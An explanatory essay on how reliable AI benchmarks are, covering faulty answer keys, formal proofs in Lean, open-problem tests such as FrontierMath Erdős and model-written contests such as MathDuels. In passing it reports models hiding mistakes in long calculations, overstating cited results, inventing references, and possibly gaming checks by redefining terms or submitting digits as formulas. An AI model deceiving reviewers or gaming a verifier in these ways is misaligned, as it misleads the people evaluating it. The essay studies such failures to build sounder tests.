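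The corrections probably can't explain the whole rise. Even if GPT-5.5 got no credit for any of the 19 faulty problems, a score of 35% on all 50 would be only 57% on the 31 sound ones. The rest of the rise to 72.5% would have to come from luck, better settings, or an easier set of problems. Luck is quite possible with only about 40 problems, and the article takes its two figures from different sources.

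SWE-bench Verified is a programming benchmark with 500 tasks. Each task gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project, and the answer key is a set of automated tests that the repaired code must pass. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. A test might do this by requiring a function name that isn't in the bug report.

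OpenAI examined tasks that models had failed, where errors should be concentrated, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. The 362 tasks OpenAI didn't examine could have tests so loose that they accept incorrect repairs, which would raise scores instead of lowering them.

The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the original repair can pass a faulty test that a better programmer would fail. OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured coding ability well. It has since estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, are also faulty. OpenAI's models compete on that benchmark, so an estimate from someone without a stake in the scores would be more credible.

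### Solving and refereeing

The most convincing check on an answer is for someone else to reach it without seeing it. Two people are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong 12-digit number by accident, so agreement is strong evidence that an answer is right even on hard questions, where disagreement is not strong evidence that it is wrong. The main exception is when both people rely on the same error, such as a published theorem that turns out to be false.

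Blind solving becomes impractical when few checkers can solve the questions. If the author is right 90% of the time and the checker 30%, they agree on only 27% of the questions. An organiser who keeps only those will discard many of the hardest. Three such checkers would together confirm about two-thirds of the correct keys if they succeeded independently, and giving each a week instead of an afternoon would help further. Both remedies take more of the experts' time.

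A referee who reads the author's solution needs less ability than a solver, but may repeat the author's mistake. Ordinary refereeing seems to miss many errors. The website systems-analysis.ru reports that a second review of 35 FrontierMath problems, done after blind peer review, found two with wrong answers and six with missing assumptions.

Two wrong answers in 35 is about 6%. Digital Applied contrasts a similar early estimate, 1 problem in 20, with the later 42%, but this comparison exaggerates how much the first reviewers missed. The 42% includes missing assumptions as well as wrong answers. If the missing assumptions affected six other problems, the second review found faults in 8 of the 35 problems, or 23%. The sample is also so small that two wrong answers are consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 19%.

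### Formal proofs

In mathematics, software can replace the referee. A *proof assistant* such as Lean checks each step of a proof written in a formal language and rejects any step that doesn't follow from the rules. An author could use one to prove that a key is correct. An organiser could instead ask solvers for formal proofs, which need no key, as *FrontierMath Erdős* does for open problems.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the author intended. For example, an author might want to state that n − 1 is always less than n. In Lean's natural numbers, which don't include negative numbers, 0 − 1 equals 0, so the statement is false when n is 0. A solver could correctly disprove it without finding anything of mathematical interest. A person still has to compare the formal statement with the question, although this usually takes much less time than checking the proof.

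Writing a formal proof can also take far longer than writing an ordinary one, and many fields don't yet have enough formal material to build on. A question about how a protein behaves in a cell can't be formalised at all.

### Review by AI models

AI models can review every question in a large test for little money. Their main disadvantage is that they raise false alarms and can support them with persuasive arguments. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, current models sometimes cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or hide a crucial mistake in a long calculation. The mathematician Daniel Litt says that students, by contrast, make errors without trying to.

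Even a fairly unreliable reviewer can save time, though. Suppose 10 of 100 answer keys are wrong, and a model flags nine of them along with nine of the 90 correct ones. Experts then examine 18 questions instead of 100 and miss only one wrong key. The saving disappears if the model's false objections take much longer to refute than a solution takes to check.

A model is also most useful as a reviewer when it can nearly solve the questions, and by then the test may be close to saturation. Models saturated Tier 4 within three months of its correction. The benchmark was therefore least reliable in its first year, when models found its questions hardest.

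### When the systems under test help correct the key

If the models that take a test also help to correct its key, the test risks becoming circular. Suppose a model with a true accuracy of 80% takes a test of 100 questions, 10 of which have wrong keys that it never matches. It initially scores 72%. The organisers then review every question on which the model and the key disagree. If they always accept the model's answer, its score rises to 100%, whereas perfect reviewers would raise it only to its true accuracy of 80%.

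The usual reply is that the model only has to identify a possible mistake, which a person can then check. For example, an author asks how many values of n² + n + 41 are prime for n from 0 to 49. She tries the first few dozen, finds only primes, and puts 50 in the key. A model then finds that n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Anyone can confirm this with one multiplication, without having to trust the model.

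This is a good reply, and some researchers have built whole tests around narrow checks of this kind. The human reviewers don't have to be perfect. If they wrongly side with the 80% model on one in ten of the 18 sound questions it failed, its score is only about two points too high. In Leipzig, one of the four late corrections differed from GPT-5.5 Pro's answer, which suggests that the authors were reworking the problems rather than just deferring to the model.

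It is often easier to show that a key is wrong than to find the right answer. The objection about 1,681 proves only that 50 is wrong. The right answer is 46, because n = 41, 44 and 49 also give composite numbers. An author who only subtracts one for 1,681 will write 49, which is also wrong. In a research-level problem, the new answer may need as much checking as the old one did, and an author may be tempted to copy the answer of the model that found the error.

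People also can't check an error that nobody has reported. When a model makes the same mistake as the question's author, its answer matches the key and the organisers have no reason to look again. Corrections that come from reviewing a model's disagreements with the key therefore tend to raise that model's score, and they may help it more than a rival whose disagreements nobody reviewed. A developer with access to the questions could add to this advantage by reporting only the errors that lowered its own model's score. This is plausible for OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, though there is no evidence that it happened.

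Organisers can reduce this bias by using reviewing models from several developers and by not telling human reviewers which answer is the key and which is the model's. They can also have people check a random sample of the questions where the model and the key agree, because any shared mistakes will be among those questions.

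## Questions whose answers nobody knows yet

An organiser who can't trust an answer key can sometimes do without one. For decades, nobody could name three cubes of whole numbers, positive or negative, that add up to 42. In 2019 Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found a solution after more than a million hours of computing time:

$$(-80538738812075974)^3+80435758145817515^3+12602123297335631^3=42$$

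A computer can check this in well under a second. Before 2019, anyone could have set this question and graded the answers, although no mathematician could solve it. AI researchers call the difference in effort between finding an answer and checking one the *generator–verifier gap*.

### Kinds of check

The three cubes are a *construction*, an object that a program can test for the required property. Another example is a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid with 668 rows and columns, filled with +1 and −1, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. There are about 10^134,327 ways to fill the grid, but a program can check a proposed grid by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows. Finding such a matrix is one of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of unsolved research problems that each come with a checking program, or *verifier*. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*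 explains that the developers test verifiers on similar problems with known solutions.

Other questions call for the best construction anyone can find. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve arranged 593 balls around another of the same size in 11-dimensional space so that all of them touched it, one more than the previous record. A grader only has to count the balls and confirm that they all touch the central one and that none overlap. Such scores have no known maximum, but they're hard to interpret, because the 593rd ball might have taken a new idea or just a longer search.

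A program can also check a formula by comparing its value with a number. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... is about 1.644934, and Leonhard Euler found that it is exactly π²/6. A proposed formula that matches such a number to 100 digits is almost certainly right, though not proved. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) uses this check, among others, in HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems. A solver could cheat by submitting the digits as the formula, so an AI judge has to reject such answers.

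Most mathematical problems require a proof of a general statement, which no program can settle by trying cases. An organiser can still check answers automatically by stating the conjecture in Lean and accepting a formal proof or disproof, so the author doesn't need to know whether the conjecture is true.

Outside mathematics, the answer may come from a future event. Someone who asks whether a bill will pass by June only has to wait. Forecasters usually give a probability *p*, and a common penalty is the *Brier score*, (p − o)², where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is *q*, the expected penalty is

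$$(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The first term is zero for a perfect forecaster, but the second remains. On events with a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who always says 70% has an average penalty of 0.21, and one who always says 60% has 0.22. Forecasting questions are easy to write, but measuring ability takes many of them. Separating these two forecasters' averages by twice the standard error takes about 340 independent questions.

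A laboratory measurement can also provide the answer to a test question. Since 1994, the organisers of CASP, a contest to predict protein shapes, have used proteins whose shapes laboratories have just determined but not published, or will soon determine. Entrants submit predictions, and the organisers compare them with the measured shapes. Writing such a question requires a laboratory instead of a theory, but each answer can take months of work, and measurement errors limit how finely the contest can separate its best entrants.

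### Announced successes on Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023, and by August 2026 the site listed 1,217, of which 652 were unsolved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), AI's greatest mathematical successes have come from these problems.

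Some early claims that AI had solved open Erdős problems were wrong. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of them (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports that an OpenAI model credited with finding a solution had only found it in the literature. By February 2026, AI tools had helped with around 100 of the problems, but Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) mentions only "at least two cases" in which ChatGPT constructed an original and valid proof.

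Epoch AI designed *FrontierMath Erdős* to give better evidence. In a 2026 lecture, Tao listed four faults in the announced successes, and *FrontierMath Erdős* adds a fifth to his list.

| Fault in announced successes | What the benchmark does |
|---|---|
| Developers report successes but not failures, so nobody knows the success rate | Fixes the list of problems in advance and reports every result |
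| The number of attempts and their cost often stay secret | Allows one attempt per problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours of working time |
| Mathematicians may have guided the model | Makes the model work alone in a published setup |
| A solution may already exist in the literature | Includes only problems that were open in August 2026 |
| Different models tried different problems | Gives every model the same problems under the same conditions |

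Bloom tried to choose the hardest and most interesting of the 652 problems. He took only those whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person produced it. His choices became 68 formal conjectures. Volunteers and researchers had already written 50 of them in Lean for an open library that Google DeepMind maintains. Epoch used AI to write the other 18, and Bloom reviewed those 18.

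Some of the 68 conjectures depend on one another. One problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each. A proof that the answer is 5 would settle all three and add more than four percentage points to a score. Seven problems concern *Sidon sets*, such as {1, 2, 5, 7}, in which all sums of two members are different. Bloom would be surprised if one insight solved all seven, but he can't rule it out.

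The model works in one isolated environment, and a checking program called Comparator runs in another. Only the text of the proof passes between them. Otherwise, the model might cheat by redefining a term in the conjecture so that the statement becomes trivially true.

### What the models solved

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra proved one conjecture for $247 and disproved the other for $218, each in about 15 hours.

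The four models' scores of zero are hard to interpret because of a floor effect. A model with a 3% chance of solving each problem, Astra's observed rate, would score zero about 13% of the time. We can't tell from the benchmark which of the four models is best, or how far any of them is from solving its first problem.

Astra's own result looks more secure, because Epoch ran further attempts with larger budgets and different setups. Astra resolved the same two conjectures in all ten attempts at them. It also resolved three others at least once, but all 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures failed. The whole series cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

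One of the three was a problem Erdős posed in 1931 about sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. With four numbers, {1, 2, 4, 8} works, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is only 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best examples previously known, it was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as you like. It succeeded in two of four attempts. The two successes cost $405 and $1,384, so neither counts towards its official 3%.

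Bloom roughly estimates that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). The *FrontierMath Erdős* results page reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. The floor therefore began to lift within about two months. But 17 out of 68 is not a model's score, because it counts solutions by both people and AI systems. A company's list of solved problems gives a success rate only if the company also lists the problems it tried.

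### Open problems that nobody had tried hard to solve

A problem may stay open for fifty years because it is extremely hard or because nobody worked on it. The Decoder reports that Tao has warned that Erdős problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that nobody has seriously studied many of the easier ones. In January 2026 he estimated that 1 to 2% of the open Erdős problems were simple enough for the AI tools of the time to solve with little human help.

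*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on less famous problems. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists sequences such as the primes, along with conjectures about them. An earlier project had used Google's Gemini to pick 500 of 2,649 conjectures that were interesting but not famous and seemed suited to automated proof. Another Gemini-based system wrote the 500 in Lean. After eight exclusions, 492 remained.

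With a budget of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%. Each success cost $6 to $10 on average. AlphaProof Nexus, a much more elaborate system, had resolved 44 conjectures. On a random subset of 100 conjectures, with a budget of $200 for each, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol 43%. Giving the models access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference. Each tenfold increase in spending raised the solve rate by about ten percentage points.

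Both of those models scored zero on *FrontierMath Erdős*, with a larger budget and a similar check. Even if Claude Fable 5's true rate there were 4%, the Erdős problems would be almost three logits harder for it than the OEIS conjectures. All of these problems were open, so knowing that a problem is open tells us very little about its difficulty. The difference in difficulty probably comes from how much work people had already done on each set. For 47% of the OEIS conjectures, the sequence's entry lists no references or links, and one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them.

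Neither set represents ordinary conjectures, because people chose the problems for being hard or easy. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) therefore drew a random sample in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*. They collected conjectures from mathematics preprints posted since February 2026, picked 200 papers at random, and took one conjecture from each. GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200, its Pro version tried those still unresolved, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that were left.

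The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A new copy of the same model reviewed each one, and 84% of these 125 solutions passed, covering about 105 of the 200 conjectures. The median cost was under $2 per conjecture at each stage. The conjectures were at most a few months old, so few people had had time to work on them. No expert has checked the solutions.

An author who collects open problems can't control how long the problems stay open. Other mathematicians published solutions to two of the open problems in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) while the paper was being written.

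### When the statement or the check is wrong

Some of the counterexamples that Jenne and colleagues collected were suspiciously simple. A model refuted one conjecture with the trivial group, which has a single element, and another with a single-point graph. The people who posed these conjectures had presumably meant to exclude such cases and forgot to say so. The models seemed to detect the omission, since several of their answers described the conjecture as refuted "exactly as stated" and then suggested a repair. An AI reviewer classed about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two stages that passed review as objects any specialist would try first.

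Translation into Lean can introduce similar mistakes. Adamczewski used the OEIS statements unchanged and considers it likely that some are wrong. When he rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's proofs with Comparator, it rejected the solutions to five conjectures because of a defect in how the project had written them. It also accepted two that the first checker had run out of resources to verify, for a new total of 144. Such errors probably affect all models alike, so they change rankings little. They matter more for claims that AI has solved an open problem, because a misstated conjecture is often easier than the intended one.

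The check is much weaker when the question can't be written in a formal language. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with about three million unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They kept the 33,916 that were at least two years old, had many views and votes, and had no answers. AI models then removed questions that were unclear or too easy, leaving 7,685, and human reviewers reduced these to 500. Most are about science and technology, but some ask for things like the title of a half-remembered science fiction story.

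Nobody had an answer key, so AI models judged the answers. They first guessed the question from the answer and compared their guess with the real question, then looked for factual and logical errors, and finally assessed the answer as a whole. The best model of summer 2025 passed on 15% of the questions. People checked answers to 91 of the 144 questions that at least one model had passed, and found correct answers to only 10. Many of the wrong answers cited references that did not exist.

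The researchers had tested the same judge on Humanity's Last Exam, where they could compare its verdicts with the key. It passed about a third of the correct answers and one in nine of the wrong ones. Suppose that only 4% of answers to the unsolved questions are correct. Of 1,000 answers, about 14 correct and 108 wrong ones would then pass, so 11% of the passing answers would be correct, which is also the share that the human reviewers found. A pass from an imperfect check becomes less reliable as questions get harder, because a larger share of the answers are wrong. Different judges also ranked the models differently, so the researchers rely on people to confirm answers before ranking the models.

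The random-sample study's review has the same weakness, although it used models more than a year newer. Its figure of 105 conjectures is best read as an upper estimate of how many the models actually resolved.

### Problems that may have no solution

A verifier for constructions can confirm that an object works, but not that no such object exists. If there is no Hadamard matrix of a certain order, every solver asked to find one will fail, however capable. Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40% of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems have no solution that its verifiers could accept. With 50 problems, that would be 5 to 20, and nobody knows which problems they are.

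Epoch runs each new flagship model four times on every problem, with web search and up to a million output tokens. It retires a problem once someone solves it and doesn't report percentage scores. Retiring solved problems keeps known answers out of the test, but it also raises the share of impossible problems on the list. Suppose 10 of 50 problems are impossible. Once solvers have solved 30 of the other 40, half of the remaining 20 are impossible.

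The first AI solution came early in 2026, when Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got an AI model to solve a hypergraph problem that the mathematician Will Brian had been unable to solve since 2019, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Epoch removed the problem in July because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough. Epoch has removed at least four other problems, according to the changelog on its *FrontierMath* open problems page. Two had verifiers that could miss correct solutions, one was not mathematically interesting enough, and one asked for a counterexample that might be too large to check.

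Verifying that an answer is right doesn't show whose ability produced it. In August, a team of three people and Claude reported a Hadamard matrix of order 668, and Epoch AI provisionally credited the solution to AI. Another team solved a famous problem about the Mathieu group M₂₃, a symmetry structure with about ten million elements, and one member said it would be practically impossible to separate the human ideas from the AI's. Epoch first listed this as a human solution, but in September it introduced a "human + AI" label for such cases.

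A conjecture in Lean is safer in this respect, because the solver can prove or disprove it. But a few conjectures may be impossible to settle from Lean's axioms, and others may have no proof short enough for anyone to find.

First Proof avoids this risk because its authors already know a proof. Another way to avoid it is to use problems that were open until recently. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collected 12,151 records of open problems and used these and other sources to build a benchmark of 200 problems with checked statements in Lean. Of the 200, 110 had solutions published in 2026. A model that had never seen the solution would face the problem as it was when still open, but the organisers would know that an answer exists.

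Seven AI systems had three hours for each of 40 such problems. Without web access, they each solved between 0 and 7. With it, the best solved 27, but in 167 of the 181 successful attempts the system had first opened a page containing the solution. Stopping early explains some of the low scores. GPT-6.1 Sol solved two problems when it could stop at any time, and seven when the organisers kept telling it how much time was left.

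Recently solved problems have another drawback. An AI system supplied the key mathematics for half of the 110 problems, and a later model from the same company may have learned from that work. Yao and colleagues removed such problems, along with those solved before a model's training data ended, which left only 15 of the 40 for OpenAI's models. Four of GPT-6.1 Sol's seven successes were among those 15.

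### What a cheap check leaves out

Organisers who need to grade answers automatically can use only problems whose solutions a computer can check. Epoch AI acknowledges that its open problems favour combinatorics and number theory, and that most call for finding a mathematical object or an algorithm. It also suggests that AI may be especially good at such problems. If so, a model's results on them would overstate its ability in the rest of mathematics. Forecasting tests have a similar bias, because organisers who want results this year have to ask about events this year.

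A check also can't measure how good someone is at asking the right question, because in a test of open problems the author has already posed the questions. *FrontierMath Erdős* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them.

Lean covers more of mathematics than a verifier for constructions, but it can make the same problem take far more work. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous Erdős problem, with an 18-page argument. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument cites a deep theorem that nobody had formalised, as Epoch AI explains. A model with a $300 budget could find such an argument and still score zero because it ran out of money before finishing the Lean version.

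## Tests in which the solvers write the questions

Chess players set problems for each other with their moves, and stronger players set harder ones, so a tournament doesn't need anyone else to write questions. Researchers have begun to test AI models in a similar way, by having them write questions for each other and criticise each other's answers.

### What a contest can and can't measure

Chess federations rate players with a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If a player rated R_A meets an opponent rated R_B, the player's expected score is

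$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A player rated 1,800 therefore expects 0.76 points from a game against a player rated 1,600. After the game, the federation adds K(S − E) to the player's rating, where S is the actual score and K is a constant, such as 20. The stronger player gains 4.8 points for a win and loses 15.2 for a defeat. This is the Rasch curve with an opponent in place of the item, and one logit equals about 174 Elo points.

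A player's expected score depends only on the gap between the two players' ratings, so a contest can separate strong players as well as it separates weak ones. A player rated 3,200 expects 0.76 points against one rated 3,000, as with any 200-point gap. On a fixed set of puzzles with a difficulty of 1,600, the same two players would score 99.99% and 99.97%.

A game can still be limited in how well it separates strong players. If correct play by both sides in chess leads to a draw, as most experts believe, two nearly perfect players will draw almost every game, even if one is slightly better. In the 1886 world championship match, 75% of the games had a winner. In Magnus Carlsen's title matches, under 25% did, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), because modern players make far fewer mistakes.

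The problem is worse in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and can consult computers. The Washington Times (2016) reported that players drew 87% of the games in a world championship final, and the new champion won four games and drew twelve. Before strong chess programs existed, Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with a score of +12, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*.

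An Elo rating measures a player's skill only relative to the other players. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged, and the top player in a club of beginners may still be weak. Ratings also cover only the task in the contest. If AI models set each other mathematics problems and never ask about knots, their ratings give no direct evidence of how well they understand knots. Organisers could tie the ratings to an outside standard by adding some questions of known difficulty or some human solvers.

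### Models that set problems for each other

A strong solver doesn't necessarily write hard questions, so Xu and colleagues measured the two skills separately in a contest called MathDuels. Each of 19 AI models wrote 30 problems and attempted those written by the other 18. The format is modeled on the 1535 mathematical duel between Fior and Tartaglia.

1. The author model writes instructions for creating a hard problem in a given area of mathematics and follows them. It then rewrites the problem to make it harder, and supplies an answer in the form of a single number or expression.
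2. Every other model attempts the problem once, and software compares its answer with the author's.
3. If any answer differs from the author's, GPT-5.4 acts as verifier. It reads the problem, the competing answers and the reasoning behind them. It rejects the problem if there is no unique answer. Otherwise it picks the answer it considers correct, which may replace the author's.
4. The researchers fit a Rasch model to the results and convert it to Elo points. A model's writing rating is the average difficulty of its problems.

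The verifier rejected 11 of the 570 problems, which left 10,062 attempts at the other 559. The models' rankings as solvers and as writers differed considerably.

| Model | Solving rating (rank) | Writing rating (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 2268 (1) | 1473 (2) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 2214 (2) | 1624 (1) |
| Grok 4.20, high effort | 1950 (7) | 1020 (19) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high effort | 1944 (8) | 1401 (4) |
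| Gemini 3 Flash, low effort | 1264 (19) | 1226 (8) |

Most of the problems were too easy. On 39% of them, every model except the author answered correctly, and average accuracy ranged from 82.5% in discrete mathematics to 92.2% in probability and statistics. Difficulty also depended heavily on how the researchers asked for the problems. When they only told four of the best authors to write a problem, solvers failed 5.1% of the time. Having the authors first write instructions for themselves raised this to 9.5%, and having them also rewrite each problem to make it harder raised it to 25%. Together, the two extra steps added about 1.8 logits of difficulty.

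As with the colouring and topology problems described earlier, technical language was a poor guide to difficulty. The hardest problems were in discrete mathematics, and they were often short and looked easier than they were because they used familiar terms. Technically worded problems also varied widely in difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a problem about how many different groups of 2,024 elements satisfy a certain condition, and only 8 of 19 models solved it. The solver first has to work out how the condition restricts the structure of the group. An algebra problem by Grok 4.20 was worded just as technically, but it needed only a standard formula and one multiplication, and every model solved it.

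Xu and colleagues argue that a contest like this won't saturate, because stronger models will write harder problems when they join. To test this, they counted the problems that at least one of three earlier leaders (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.5) failed. Such problems made up 27.6% of those written by the two newest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and 8.0% of those written by the other models. If the three leaders were equally likely to fail and failed independently, each failed about 10% of the newest models' problems and just under 3% of the rest.

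The newcomers' problems seem to have been harder, but an earlier leader still solved about 90% of them. The number of problems in the comparison is also unclear. The researchers report 275 from the newcomers, but two models writing 30 each would produce only 60.

### Judging answers by looking for mistakes

In MathDuels, a problem needs an answer short enough for software to compare. Marro and colleagues wanted a method that would also work for long solutions that people can't fully check. They argue that ordinary benchmarks stop working when at least one of four conditions holds:

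- People can't reliably write questions that are hard enough for the best models.
- People can't verify the answer key in practice, even if a model proposes one.
- People can't assess a whole answer.
- Labels such as "hard" lose their meaning, because people can't tell a difficult question from a faulty one.

Mathematics in 2026 met these conditions at most partly. For example, many answer keys were wrong, but First Proof's referees could still grade whole proofs.

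A person can often check a specific objection without understanding the whole answer, as in the earlier example of counting primes. *Critique-Resilient Benchmarking*, a method by Marro and colleagues, relies on this.

An argument between two models can also help a weaker judge find the mistake. Suppose two models disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps. The judge asks both for their value at step 512. If the values differ, the first disagreement is in the first half; otherwise, it is in the second. After ten such questions, only one step remains, and the judge can check it by hand. Many arguments are harder to divide into steps, but theorists have proved that judges with limited time can settle disputes of this general kind over a broad class of problems.

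Marro and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each wrote one question, with an answer, in each of 44 areas of mathematics, 352 in all. The other seven models then looked for faults. The organisers admitted a question only if none of them showed that it was badly posed and the answer survived every objection. A model could try up to five times in each area. The organisers admitted 271 questions in total, including all 44 from each of the four strongest models but only 8 from GPT-3.5.

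Each of the other models then answered every admitted question, and the model that wrote it either accepted or objected to each answer. The possible objections were that the answer contained an error, that the question was badly posed, or that the answer was too obscure to check. The two models could debate the objection, and a panel of uninvolved models voted on it. If the panel was not unanimous, a person with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided whether the objection was right.

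The researchers convert the results into ratings with this formula:

$$P(\text{answer survives})=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\beta-\alpha-\delta))}$$

Here β is the answering model's strength, α is the author's strength as a question writer, and δ is how much harder the question is than that author's average. With β = 3, α = 1 and δ = 0.5, the answer survives 82% of the time. α includes the author's skill at finding mistakes, because an author gains nothing from a hard question if they don't notice that an answer is wrong.

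The method needed little human time. People ruled on 61 objections in the main experiment and 125 in preliminary runs, which took about 90 person-hours in total, or roughly half an hour per ruling. First Proof needed one and a half person-days per proof, but its mathematics was much harder. One question in this experiment, written by Claude Opus 4.5, was to find the singular points and genus of a particular curve, which is a typical exercise for a graduate student. A mathematician could have checked the whole answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works on questions beyond human understanding.

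The answering ratings agreed well with scores on three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations from 0.82 to 0.85. A high correlation was easy to get, though, because the eight models fell into two groups of very different strength. On one of the competitions, AIME 2025, the four strong models scored from 89% to 96% and the four weak ones from 6% to 20%. A method that separated these groups but ordered the models at random within each would have an average correlation of 0.76.

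The four strong models also answered 97% to 99% of the questions correctly, as judged by GPT-5.4. Scores this close to the maximum left little room to measure differences among the best takers, even though the models wrote the questions.

### Do models write questions beyond their own ability?

Better solvers tend to write harder questions, but far from always. Marro and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between how well models write questions and how well they answer them. They tested only eight models, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.94, and the gap between strong and weak models may account for most of the correlation. The MathDuels ratings give a similar correlation of about 0.6 across 19 models.

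The clearest case of a weak solver writing fairly hard questions is Gemini 3 Flash at low effort, a setting that makes the model reason less before it answers. It was the worst solver in MathDuels, but its problems were harder on average than those of 11 other models. For the four models that took part at both high and low effort, low effort reduced solving ratings by 310 to 680 points and writing ratings by 127 to 416. The writing rating fell less than the solving rating for three of these models and about as much for the fourth. Thinking time may therefore matter more for solving a problem than for writing one, though the writing ratings also varied less overall.

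Even so, most models wrote problems well within their own ability. If solving and writing ratings share one scale, as the method implies, the typical model's solving rating was about 640 points above the average difficulty of its problems, so it would solve a problem of that difficulty about 98% of the time. Only Gemini 3 Flash at low effort wrote problems close to its own level on average, which suggests that some of them were beyond it. Neither project had models attempt their own questions without knowing they had written them, which would have tested this directly.

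Some models wrote questions that they then answered wrongly. Kimi K2.5 wrote a problem that amounts to counting the ways to choose hours on a clock face so that any two chosen hours are at least three hours apart. The correct answer is 98, including the choices of no hours or only one, but Kimi answered 199. The question was too hard for Kimi, at least on that attempt, but easy for nearly all the other models, sixteen of which got it right.

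These results don't transfer directly to people. A model in MathDuels used the same general knowledge to write and solve problems, and its opponents had learned from much of the same text. Mathematicians can draw on specialist knowledge, unpublished results and extra time, few of which the models had in the contests.

The correlation between writing and solving could therefore be quite different in people. In the Stanford quiz experiment, people wrote questions for their peers, but the questions covered general knowledge, and the experiment didn't measure how well the same people did at both writing and solving. In a closer comparison, several mathematicians from one field would write problems for each other and solve them, with the same time limits for everyone.

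### Mistakes that all the models share

A contest can reward a wrong answer if all the models give it. The verifier in MathDuels runs only when a solver's answer differs from the author's, so it misses any mistake that all 19 models make.

The same weakness affects systems that train a model on its own questions. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), a model writes a problem, answers it several times, and treats the most common answer as correct. This can work well when mistakes are scattered. On one set of test problems, a small model trained this way reached 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for a version rewarded only for formatting. But if a model has a 60% chance of making one particular mistake, that mistake will be the majority answer in nine independent attempts 73% of the time, and in 25 attempts 85% of the time.

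Marro and colleagues looked for undetected mistakes by comparing pairs of surviving answers to the same question. GPT-5.4 judged that the answers contradicted each other in 4.2% of pairs, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs of the strongest models. The researchers take this as a sign that fewer wrong answers survive as models improve. That may be true, but two models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other, so the comparison can't detect shared mistakes, which matter most here.

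GPT-5.4 was both the best solver in MathDuels and the verifier, so it decided disputes about its own answers and could have favoured itself. Xu and colleagues repeated the verification of 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two models agreed on whether to exclude a problem 97.5% of the time, and on the correct answer to the remaining problems 99.4% of the time. This is good evidence that GPT-5.4 did not systematically favour itself, but weaker evidence that the chosen answers were right, because two leading models may share a misconception.

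Marro and colleagues also report that weak models made reliable judges. GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 agreed with 95% of its critiques. Judging from the published figures, this comparison seems to have covered only critiques that alleged an error. If so, GPT-3.5 raised few false alarms, but we can't tell how many errors it missed. The ranking of the eight models hardly changed when weak models replaced the human judges. However, people had ruled on only 44 disputed answers out of 1,897, so the new judges' decisions could hardly have affected the ranking.

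### Trick questions and answers that merely survive

Giving a model points when others fail can reward it for writing unfair questions. Both contests have safeguards against the simplest tricks. In MathDuels, the verifier removes ambiguous problems, and an author whose own answer is wrong gets limited credit for difficulty. In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, authors must defend their own answers before a question can count.

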